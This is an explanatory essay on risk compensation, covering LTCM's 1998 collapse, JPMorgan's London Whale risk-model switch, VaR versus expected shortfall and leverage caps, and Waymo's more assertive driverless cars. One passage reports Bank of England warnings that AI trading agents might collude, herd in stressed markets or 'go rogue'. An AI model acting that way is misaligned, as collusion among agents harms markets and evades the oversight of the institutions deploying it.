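LTCM did not follow its target this strictly, since its volatility stayed well below 20 percent for years. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that good opportunities had been drying up, which may have been another reason for the payout. But that doesn't explain why the managers kept the old positions on the smaller capital. They evidently thought the fund was safer than it needed to be.

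### August and September 1998

The table shows how leverage changed, assuming that the fund's investments stayed at about $125 billion throughout.

| Date | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before the payout | $7.5 billion | 17 |
| January 1, 1998 | $4.8 billion | 26 |
| July 31 | $4.1 billion | 30 |
| August 31 | $2.3 billion | 54 |

On August 17, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily sold securities, which the fund had typically sold short, and dumped the slightly riskier ones it had bought. Price gaps widened in almost all its trades at once. The fund lost $550 million on August 21 and $1.8 billion over the month.

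The model's figure of 14.5 percent, applied to the $7.5 billion the fund had before the payout, implies that monthly results would typically vary by about $310 million. If monthly results followed a bell curve, a loss of $1.8 billion in one month would happen less than once in ten million years.

Part of the error was that the fund's model underestimated the correlations between its trades, which measure how far they gain and lose together. The fund had seen correlations of 0.1 or less and assumed about 0.3 to be safe, but in the crisis they rose to about 0.7. MacKenzie lists 13 major positions. If they were equal, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the volatility of the whole portfolio by only about 40 percent, so the individual price gaps must also have moved much further than the fund had allowed for.

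After its August losses, the fund still had about $4 billion to work with, including a bank credit line, and was using $2.1 billion of that. On September 2, Meriwether wrote to the investors about the losses and invited them to invest more, because wider gaps meant larger profits when they closed. The letter was on the internet within minutes.

Other traders now expected LTCM to collapse and acted on that expectation. The price of hurricane bonds, which pay investors to take on insurers' storm risk, fell 20 percent that day because LTCM owned some, although hurricanes had become no more likely. Banks that had bought options from the fund could demand more collateral when the options rose in value. There was hardly any trading to set a price, so the banks chose high prices in order to hold as much of the fund's money as possible if it failed. This cost LTCM about $1 billion, nearly half its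 losses in September.

On September 23, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund, after talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The original owners kept about $400 million. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. Its managers had set the leverage, but much of the loss from a default would have fallen on other firms.

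### The trades that everyone copied

MacKenzie rejects the popular explanation that Long-Term Capital Management collapsed because its traders trusted their models too much. The traders had often built the models themselves and knew where they were flawed. They deliberately raised their risk estimates, tested the portfolio against events such as a huge stock market crash, and bought what amounted to insurance against a default by Italy. Many of the trades, like the one in Royal Dutch and Shell, needed no elaborate model.

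Meriwether said LTCM's success led other firms to copy it. He recalled bosses elsewhere telling their traders, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" Some copied trades they had seen or heard about, and others found the same opportunities independently. By 1998 many firms held overlapping positions that together formed one enormous portfolio.

In July the new owners of Salomon Brothers closed its American arbitrage desk and sold the positions quickly, which hurt every firm that held similar ones. After Russia's default, many of those firms began selling. Some managers lost their nerve, some hedge funds feared that their investors would withdraw, and some banks had reached their value-at-risk limits. LTCM had expected other traders to buy when the price gaps got wide enough, but those traders were selling too.

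If fear alone had moved prices, similar gaps should have widened by similar amounts everywhere. MacKenzie compares swap spreads, the gaps between the fixed interest rate on a swap contract and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. Fear should widen these too, because swaps depend on banks staying solvent.

| Country | LTCM's position | Rise in swap spread by September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
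| UK | Bet on a narrower spread | 0.40 points |
| US | Bet on a narrower spread | 0.23 points |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.07 points |
| France | Bet on a wider spread | 0.06 points |

Spreads widened most where widening would lose money for LTCM and its imitators. In France, where unwinding the trade meant pushing the spread down, the spread barely moved. MacKenzie had price data for nine of the 13 major positions, and all nine fit the crowding explanation. But much of this data came from JWM Partners, the fund's successor, and many of the people he interviewed had worked for LTCM, which looks better if crowding caused its losses.

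He also points to September 2001, when the terrorist attacks again sent investors rushing to safer assets. JWM Partners held trades broadly similar to LTCM's and roughly broke even that month. Far fewer firms held such trades by then, which supports his explanation, but JWM also had lower leverage than LTCM, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences.

MacKenzie thinks leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why prices moved as they did. He notes that the fund's leverage ratio of 27 in early 1998 matched the average for the five largest investment banks later that year. But the Working Group judged that LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio, and banks have other income to absorb losses.

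Leverage decided whether the fund survived. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it paid out to investors and suffered the same losses, it would have had about $3.1 billion left at the rescue. It would probably have lost less, since fewer people would have expected it to fail. The investors who took the payout benefited, because they had their money out before August.

Crowding, in which many traders hold the same positions, is a harder problem for a forecaster than a wrong formula. Past prices couldn't show how traders would behave when they all had to sell the same positions, because so many traders had never held them at once before. Traders had crowded into those positions because the early forecasts were good.

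### Risk that traders produce themselves

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare the crisis to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in 2000. When the bridge swayed a little, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which made it sway more. The engineers had assumed that thousands of people walking at random would never fall into step. Walking in step was very unlikely while the bridge was still but almost certain once it moved.

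A falling market can synchronise borrowers in the same way. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets and $4 of capital, a leverage of 25. If prices fall 1 percent, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital. To get its leverage back to 25, it must cut its assets to $75 by selling almost a quarter of them. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again.

Danielsson and Shin argue that risk managers treat markets like roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, when markets in a crisis are more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. Traders like LTCM's who follow the same measure of risk can cause a crash, whereas half a million farmers who follow the same monsoon forecast may all lose their crops but can't cause the drought. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand model market risk as the level at which the risk people perceive matches the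 risk their reactions create.

The feedback also works in calm markets, where it is harder to notice. Danielsson and Shin say the quiet years encouraged traders to borrow more and put more money into the same trades, which narrowed the price gaps further. Each firm could take the narrowing as a sign that the trades were safe, although the firms' own buying caused part of it.

### Calm before crises

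One collapse can't show that calm markets generally lead to trouble. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this in *Learning from History*, using data from 60 countries that covered up to 211 years and 259 banking crises. They compared each country's stock market volatility with its own slowly changing trend. After accounting for factors such as government debt and inflation, they found that long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest after five years of calm, when volatility 1 percent below trend went with a 1.01 percent higher probability of a crisis.

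Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, their estimates based on low volatility rank the crisis year as more dangerous about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The estimates are informative but would make a poor alarm, because a typical rich country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years. If the scores follow bell curves, an alarm sensitive enough to catch 70 percent of crises would also go off in about 32 percent of ordinary years, and only about one alarm in 17 would be right.

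They also found that after calm spells, lending grew unusually fast and financial firms raised their leverage, which is the intermediate step that risk compensation predicts. The lending data start only in the 1960s and the leverage data in the 1980s.

The link is absent before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. It is also absent in a sample of 24 richer countries from 1967 to 2006, and weaker in emerging economies. Easy credit might both calm markets and encourage risky lending, but the main result held after controlling for interest rates and credit.

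Audzei (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Excessive Risk*, shows how calm could lead rational banks to take on more total risk than before, an offset above 1. In her model, banks pay for research that improves their forecasts of a risky asset. When the market is calmer, they buy more of the asset and less research, which makes their forecasts worse. Their portfolios end up riskier than in a volatile market.

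### Traders that use the same AI

LTCM's imitators had to work out its trades from gossip and from watching what it bought. Firms that use the same AI model on the same data might arrive at the same positions without watching each other.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI models and data could take similar positions and make selloffs worse, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The Bank also said AI could reduce herding by improving risk management and making investment strategies more individual.

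*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April 2026 that it was simulating these risks, with a focus on herding in stressed markets. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said in November that AI trading agents might also collude, or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's November assessment considers many agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

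These are warnings about what could happen. Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue. But firms can crowd into the same trades long before agents place the orders if enough human traders use the same model's forecasts.

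## JPMorgan's new risk model and the London Whale loss

In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, already held positions too large for its risk limit. The bank then adopted a new model that halved the estimated risk, and the unit tripled its holdings within the quarter. The positions eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, by contrast, raised its leverage after its results had been steadier than its model predicted.

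### What value at risk leaves out

The limit was on value at risk (VaR), which at JPMorgan was the daily loss that a model predicted the portfolio would exceed on only 5 days in 100. Banks often calculate VaR by working out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year, then ranking the results. With 250 days, the 5-in-100 VaR is roughly the 13th-worst loss.

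Losses beyond that point don't affect the figure. Suppose two trading desks have these results over 100 days, in millions of dollars.

| | Six worst daily losses | VaR (exceeded on 5 days in 100) | Average of the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Desk B | 10, 11, 12, 27, 50, 400 | 10 | 100 |

A manager who looks only at VaR would think the desks equally risky and let both grow to the same size. VaR can miss a trade's risk entirely. Suppose a desk sells insurance that brings in $1 million on 99 days out of 100 and loses $80 million on the other day. Its sixth-worst day is a gain, so its VaR is zero or less. If it sells ten times as much, it will lose $800 million on the bad day, but its VaR will still be zero or less.

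### A limit, a breach and a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, traded credit default swaps, contracts in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a company defaults. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. Late that year it made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt.

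In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its holdings weighted by their estimated risk. Regulators use this total to set how much capital a bank needs. Selling positions would have reduced it, but at a loss. In January the traders instead added positions that would gain when the old ones lost. On paper, the two sides would partly cancel out, so the portfolio could grow while needing less capital.

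The portfolio's VaR went over its limit in the same month, and for four days it pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in that limit. Meanwhile, analysts in the office argued that the VaR model was too conservative, and the bank rushed a replacement through its approval process at the end of January.

For the same positions, the old model put the office's VaR at $132 million and the new one at $66 million. The office's limit was $95 million. If VaR grows in proportion to position size, the office would have had to shrink its positions by 28 percent under the old model and could have expanded them by 44 percent under the new one.

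Part of the reduction came from mistakes. Staff ran the new model through spreadsheets and entered data by hand. A JPMorgan task force later found that one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates, when the designer had intended to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, the correct calculation gives a change of 9.5 percent and the faulty one gives 4.8 percent. The error probably halved the volatility in that part of the model. JPMorgan withdrew the model in May, when it announced the first $2 billion of losses.

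GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports the restated figures for the office's VaR. For the first quarter of 2012, it was $67 million under the new method and $129 million under the old one, but for the first quarter of 2011, it was $60 million under both. A comparison on the 2011 portfolio would therefore have suggested that the choice of model hardly mattered. The methods gave different results only once the portfolio had become large and complicated. Investors couldn't compare the methods, because JPMorgan did not mention the change when it first reported its results in April.

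### Which warnings the bank believed

Managers had several measures of the same portfolio. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes how they treated each one.

| Measure | Reading in early 2012 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Old VaR model | $132 million, above the $95 million limit | The bank replaced the model |
| New VaR model | $66 million | The bank accepted it |
| Comprehensive risk measure, the possible loss in an extremely bad year | $6.3 billion | A senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage" |
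| Sensitivity to a small change in the price of credit insurance | More than ten times over its limit by mid-April | Staff disputed the measure and the limit |

The manager who dismissed the $6.3 billion figure did so because it was two or three times as high as earlier ones, and a sudden jump like that can be a calculation error. But the portfolio was also growing very fast, and nobody was as suspicious of the sudden fall in VaR under the new model.

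The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck. The measure estimates the loss in roughly the worst year in a thousand, so it did not predict that the portfolio would lose this much in 2012. It did show that a loss of that size was possible, which the daily VaR of $66 million did not.

Choosing models this way produces a version of the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Suppose two models estimate a portfolio's risk, each is right on average, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 30 percent. An operator who always uses the lower estimate will understate the risk by about 17 percent on average. An operator who uses the lowest of four such estimates will understate it by about 31 percent.

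Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reports that by 2013 the bank had used at least four models for these positions since January 2012. The last switch had an insignificant effect on the average VaR of the investment bank's businesses. Banks can have honest reasons to change models, since one that is too conservative makes them give up profitable trades. The January 2012 switch was suspicious because it lowered the measured risk, and because the complaint about the old model came when that model was blocking the trades.

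The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers estimated risk or required capital. The recommendation deliberately targets reductions because an operator who wants a larger stake already has a motive to look for errors in a high estimate, but somebody else has to check a low one.

### How much the model contributed

The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The bank did not expect to lose anything close to that much, but a position that size was hard to sell. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who built much of it, the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move the market. A VaR based on past prices assumes that a bank can trade without moving prices, so it leaves out almost all of this risk.

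The faulty model may have caused the growth. The timing and the restated VaR of $129 million are consistent with that explanation. Under the old model, the office would have been over its limit for much of the quarter, and its managers would have had to cut positions or keep asking for exceptions. The chief executive had already been told of a breach of the whole bank's limit.

But the traders had another reason to expand, because their plan to reduce required capital relied on adding positions and began before the bank approved the new model. The office also ignored or explained away its other limits. From January through April, it breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. An organisation that tolerated those breaches might simply have raised the VaR limit as well.

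Hiding losses also kept the trading going. According to the Senate subcommittee, the traders moved from valuing positions at the midpoint of dealers' quoted prices to picking more favourable prices in the range. By mid-March this had hidden $432 million in losses. On April 10 the office first reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then changed the figure to $400 million 90 minutes later. JPMorgan eventually cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. American prosecutors charged two of the traders over the valuations but dropped the charges in 2017.

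Senior managers would probably have stopped the trading earlier if they had known the true losses, whichever VaR model they used. The head of the office ordered the traders to stop on March 23, but by then the position was too big to exit cheaply.

The new model therefore probably allowed the larger positions more than it caused them. It ended the one limit breach that top managers were watching, when the unit already wanted to expand. This reverses the usual order of risk compensation, because JPMorgan first wanted a larger stake, or at least didn't want to shrink the one it had, and then adopted a forecast that allowed it. The two sequences are easy to confuse from the figures alone, since estimated risk falls and positions rise in both.

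They need different remedies, though, since honest accuracy figures do little for an operator who can choose which figures to believe.

### A trader who obeys the limit exactly

Now suppose that a bank has an accurate model and that its traders never break their limit. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational trader would do under these conditions. The trader knows the odds, can buy any pattern of gains and losses at market prices, and must satisfy

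P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

where W is final wealth, F is a floor chosen in advance, and α is the permitted chance of ending below it. An α of 1 means no limit, and an α of 0 means the trader must never end below the floor.

In an invented example, an investor with $100 faces a 70 percent chance of a good year, a 25 percent chance of a poor one and a 5 percent chance of a terrible one. A contract for each kind of year pays $1 if that year comes. The contracts cost 58, 32 and 10 cents respectively. The contract for the terrible year costs twice its expected payout of 5 cents, because almost everybody wants money in a terrible year.

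If the investor wants the fastest long-run growth, like Kelly's gambler, the best plan is to spend money in proportion to the chances: $70 on the good year, $25 on the poor year and $5 on the terrible one.

Then a manager imposes a VaR limit, under which the chance of ending below $90 must be at most 5 percent. The poor year has a higher chance than that, so the investor spends $28.80 to guarantee $90 in it. The terrible year has a chance of exactly 5 percent, so the limit allows the investor to end below $90 in it. The remaining $71.20 has to cover the good and terrible years, and the investor ends up with less in each than before.

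| | Good year (70%) | Poor year (25%) | Terrible year (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $121 | $78 | $50 |
| VaR limit | $115 | $90 | $47 |
| Limit on expected loss | $111 | $90 | $70 |

The VaR limit cuts the chance of losing more than $10 from 30 percent to 5 percent, and the average loss, counting good years as zero, from about $8 to about $5. But it raises the worst loss from $50 to about $53, because the investor funds protection in the poor year partly by reducing protection in the terrible one.

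Basak and Shapiro proved that this pattern holds for any ordinary cautious investor. When the limit binds, the investor insures fully against moderately bad outcomes and leaves the worst ones, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Those outcomes cost the most to insure against, and making a breach smaller does not help the investor meet a VaR limit.

The effect is easy to exaggerate. In their numerical cases, losses in the worst states were only 1 to 10 percent larger with a VaR limit than with no limit. Their better-known figure of two to ten times compares the VaR limit with a limit on expected losses, which caps the cost of insuring the whole shortfall below the floor. (The last row of the table uses such a limit, set at $2.) For more cautious investors over three months, though, the two limits gave nearly the same losses.

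The trader's stake also changes as the deadline approaches. In the paper's main illustration, the trader has a year, must keep the chance of losing more than 10 percent of wealth to 1 percent, and would hold stocks worth 1.6 times wealth without that limit. Under the limit, the trader usually holds less. But the formula implies that a trader who has lost about 29 percent by midyear starts to hold more than 1.6 times wealth, and that the stake can reach about 2.8 times wealth if losses get worse. The trader needs a large gain to get back above the floor of 90 percent of starting wealth, and further losses don't count as another breach.

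Only about 1 trader in 160 would be past that turning point halfway through the year. But these cases occur after large losses, when other traders are likely to be in trouble too. When Basak and Shapiro put many such traders into a model of the whole market, stock prices swung more in falling markets and less in rising ones. They suggested this might help explain the losses at banks and hedge funds in August 1998.

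The result is weaker under other assumptions. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to a model of this kind and found that the investor moved towards protecting the floor in every case, which reduced the problem. There is also no sign that JPMorgan's traders were following the strategy in the paper. Still, the theory implies that even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have made a VaR limit safe by itself, because the limit does not cap the worst loss.

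### Expected shortfall

Regulators have partly accepted this criticism. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in the rules for trading risk. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the cutoff. It is $13 million for Desk A and $100 million for Desk B, as the last column of the table shows.

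The committee replaced a VaR that losses should exceed on 1 day in 100 with the average loss on the worst 2.5 days in 100. If results follow a bell curve, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The new measure therefore leads to much higher capital requirements only when the worst days are worse than a bell curve would predict, as they usually are in markets. A desk can no longer sell unlimited insurance against a disaster, provided that the disaster appears in the data.

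That proviso matters because expected shortfall depends even more than VaR on the rare losses that a model is worst at estimating. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5 percent is about six days, and a calm year may contain no disaster. Expected shortfall also doesn't protect against a bad formula. If the London model had halved the size of every price change, its expected shortfall would have been half the right figure too.

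American regulators proposed their version of the change in 2023, as part of a larger increase in capital requirements. Banks objected strongly, and the agencies began rewriting the proposal.

### A cap that ignores the forecast

The leverage ratio is a different kind of limit, because no estimate of risk goes into it.

leverage ratio = capital / total exposure

Total exposure includes loans, bonds, cash and other assets at full value, however safe they are, plus an amount for derivatives and other commitments. A minimum ratio of 5 percent limits total exposure to 20 times capital, and a minimum of 3 percent limits it to about 33 times. Banks have had to meet international standards like these since the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

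The argument for a leverage ratio is much the same as the argument for capping a gambler's stake. A bank can't meet the ratio by switching to a model that shows less risk. The ratio also applies to trades that look safe because they offset one another, as the London trades were meant to. If a 5 percent ratio had counted the whole $106 billion increase in the portfolio, JPMorgan would have needed $5.3 billion of extra capital. It could have found that much, but the trades would no longer have looked like a way to save capital.

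A bank-wide cap would not have prevented the loss by itself, because the portfolio was small compared with JPMorgan's total assets of more than $2 trillion. A simple limit on the size of that portfolio would have been more useful, if managers had enforced it.

The main argument against the leverage ratio is that it treats every dollar of assets alike. A bank with $5 of capital and $100 of assets meets a 5 percent minimum whether it holds $20 of business loans and $80 of government bonds, or the reverse. If business loans lose 10 percent in a bad year, the bank loses $2 with the first mix, but $8 with the second, which makes it insolvent. A bank at the minimum can't add assets without more capital, but it can earn more by swapping bonds for loans, so the leverage ratio may itself lead to risk compensation. For this reason regulators use it alongside risk-weighted requirements, and most want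 it to be a backstop that rarely binds.

The cap also makes it costly for banks to hold government bonds or trade them for customers, because the profits are thin and the capital charge is the same as for a risky loan. For this reason, the Federal Reserve temporarily left government bonds and bank reserves out of the calculation in the market panic of spring 2020.

The United States has since relaxed the rule. Every large bank there must still have a ratio of at least 3 percent. Until recently, the eight largest banking groups had to keep 5 percent to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses, and their main deposit-taking banks needed 6 percent to count as well capitalised. Regulators adopted a new rule in November 2025, and it took effect in April 2026. The extra amount above 3 percent is now half of a surcharge based on each group's importance to the financial system, with a limit of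 1 percentage point for the deposit-taking banks.

For JPMorgan, whose surcharge under the relevant method is 2.5 percent, the group's requirement fell from 5 to 4.25 percent, raising its leverage cap from 20 to about 23.5. The requirement for its main bank fell from 6 to 4 percent, raising the bank's cap from about 17 to 25.

The regulators argued that the old ratio had become the tightest limit on some banks and discouraged them from dealing in government bonds when the market needed them to. They estimated that required capital would fall by less than 2 percent for the banking groups as a whole, but by more than a quarter for their deposit-taking banks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who opposed the change, expected banks to pay out the freed capital or put it into their most profitable activities, and to increase their dealing in government bonds only slightly. If Barr is right,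 banks will put some of the freed capital into riskier assets, and the main limit on those assets will be the requirements that depend on estimates of risk.

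## Waymo's decision to make its cars more assertive

In 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, made its cars more assertive because their caution was holding back growth, much as JPMorgan had adopted a more permissive risk model because the old one was blocking its traders. Waymo's cars had a good safety record when the company made the change, and by most measures it has stayed good. But they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways.

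### Prediction and the margin

A driverless car's software tracks the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians nearby, predicts where each could be over the next few seconds, and plans a path that avoids those places. The predictions are sometimes wrong, so the car needs a safety margin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is passing a cyclist and its designers accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of contact. If errors in the cyclist's predicted sideways position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the car must leave a gap of about 128 cm. If better software cuts the standard deviation to 20 cm, the car needs only 85 cm, so it can pass on narrow streets where it used to wait behind. As in the warehouse example, the risk each time stays the same, but the car now passes more often. If it had kept the old gap, the calculated risk per pass would have fallen almost to zero.

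If the designers think the error is 20 cm when it is really 25 cm, the chance of contact is about 1 in 3,000, over thirty times the chance they accepted.

Designers can also shrink the gap by accepting more risk, without improving prediction. A cyclist cannot tell whether a smaller gap comes from better prediction or from accepting more risk.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's cars used to be extremely polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes a rider who avoided taking them downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other go first, as Bindley recalls in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*

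By June 2025 the San Francisco news site SFist was reporting that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, later told Bindley that the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", and said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His example was a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either, and most people would go around the truck, as Waymo's cars now do.

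Riders noticed that the cars left smaller gaps between themselves and other vehicles. The rider who used to avoid downtown trips now takes them happily, though she says the cars sometimes get closer to others than a human driver would.

David Margines, another Waymo product director, argues that the change also made the cars safer. Other people on the road expect a car to drive as a human would, he said, so "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable." He said Waymo's data supported this, but SFist had not seen the data. The argument is plausible, since a driver who expects the car ahead to go may rear-end it when it hesitates.

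Neither manager said in these interviews that better prediction of other drivers had made the change possible. Ludwick's reasons were growth and traffic flow, and Margines's was that other drivers would find the cars easier to predict. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco engineering professor who has been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". That would fit better prediction, but an observer can't tell whether a car leaves less room because it predicts better or because its designers accept more risk. The evidence here shows that an operator with a good record chose bolder behaviour in order to grow, but it doesn't show that better forecasts led to that choice, as a clear case of risk compensation would require.

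The change also has no clear starting date. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who had already recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past him as he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

### From a U-turn to a freeway ban

In September 2025 a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno, California. They pulled it over but could not issue a ticket, because state law did not yet let police cite a car without a driver.

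The school bus cases were more serious. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit, and in December Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars. Federal investigators are also looking into a January incident in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

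Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later added Miami and Austin. On May 18, 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides, told regulators in June about more than a dozen such cases, and resumed the rides later in the year.

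On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents.

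Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 19 it filed two recalls. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars for that problem on November 6.

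The bolder driving may have contributed to some of these incidents, though this is a guess. A car that can go around a stopped delivery truck must also recognise the stopped vehicles it should never pass, such as a school bus with flashing lights or a patrol car holding back traffic. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed software update might explain the school bus incidents. Waymo declined to address her suggestion directly and said it tests every major update rigorously.

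This explanation fits the closed-lane incidents less well, because a less assertive car that misread the cones would also have driven into the closure. Those incidents have more to do with Waymo's decision to put the cars on freeways.

### Harm per mile

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or death was 95 percent lower.

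The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate of crashes serious enough to report to police 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, on a small sample, it was 4 percent higher. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover the assertive driving of 2025.

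Counting crashes the same way for people and machines is difficult. The institute had to discard about a quarter of the driverless crash reports because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or described bumps that nobody would have reported to police (Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026)). Waymo raises its figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that correction, the 82 percent would be about 74 percent.

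Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects further objections from researchers:

- The cars had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo partly answers this by leaving freeways out of the human figures too and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
- About half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. But crashes in which an airbag goes off don't depend on who is aboard, and those are also 82 percent fewer.
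- Remote staff sometimes help the cars, and the public doesn't know how often. This matters less for judging the service as a whole than for judging how it would cope without them.
- Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either, while American drivers average one death per 80 million miles.

We can learn very little from the last figure. At the average rate, two or more deaths would occur in 127 million miles almost half the time. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would take more than eight years to reach that total.

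Koopman's other objection applies more directly to the assertive software. The 82 percent figure combines data from every version of the software since the service began, so a good early record could hide a worse recent one. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates.

Waymo's published totals allow a rough before-and-after comparison. EVMagz reports that by June 2025, about when the new driving style was attracting attention, the cars had driven 96 million miles with 79 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. A year later the totals were 271 million miles and 82 percent, which implies a reduction of about 83 percent over the 175 million miles in between. By this measure the cars did not become more dangerous per mile, and they may have become slightly safer.

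Airbag crashes seem to have become more frequent later in the year, though. Waymo's update at 170 million miles reported 83 percent fewer than the human benchmark. The three figures imply very roughly 15 airbag crashes in the first 74 million miles after June 2025, and 35 in the next 101 million. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and Waymo was also driving more in newer cities such as Austin and Atlanta.

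A steady crash rate doesn't rule out risk compensation either. The software probably improved in many ways during that year, and the same cars might have crashed even less if they had not become more assertive. Without knowing how much less, nobody can calculate how much of the safety gain was lost to more assertive driving.

### More miles and harder roads

Harm per mile can fall while total harm rises, as happened with the larger truck convoys. By Ludwick's explanation, the purpose of the change was growth, and Waymo did grow afterward. Its cars drove almost twice as far in the year after June 2025 as in all the years before. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 117 that year, compared with about 64 in all the earlier driving.

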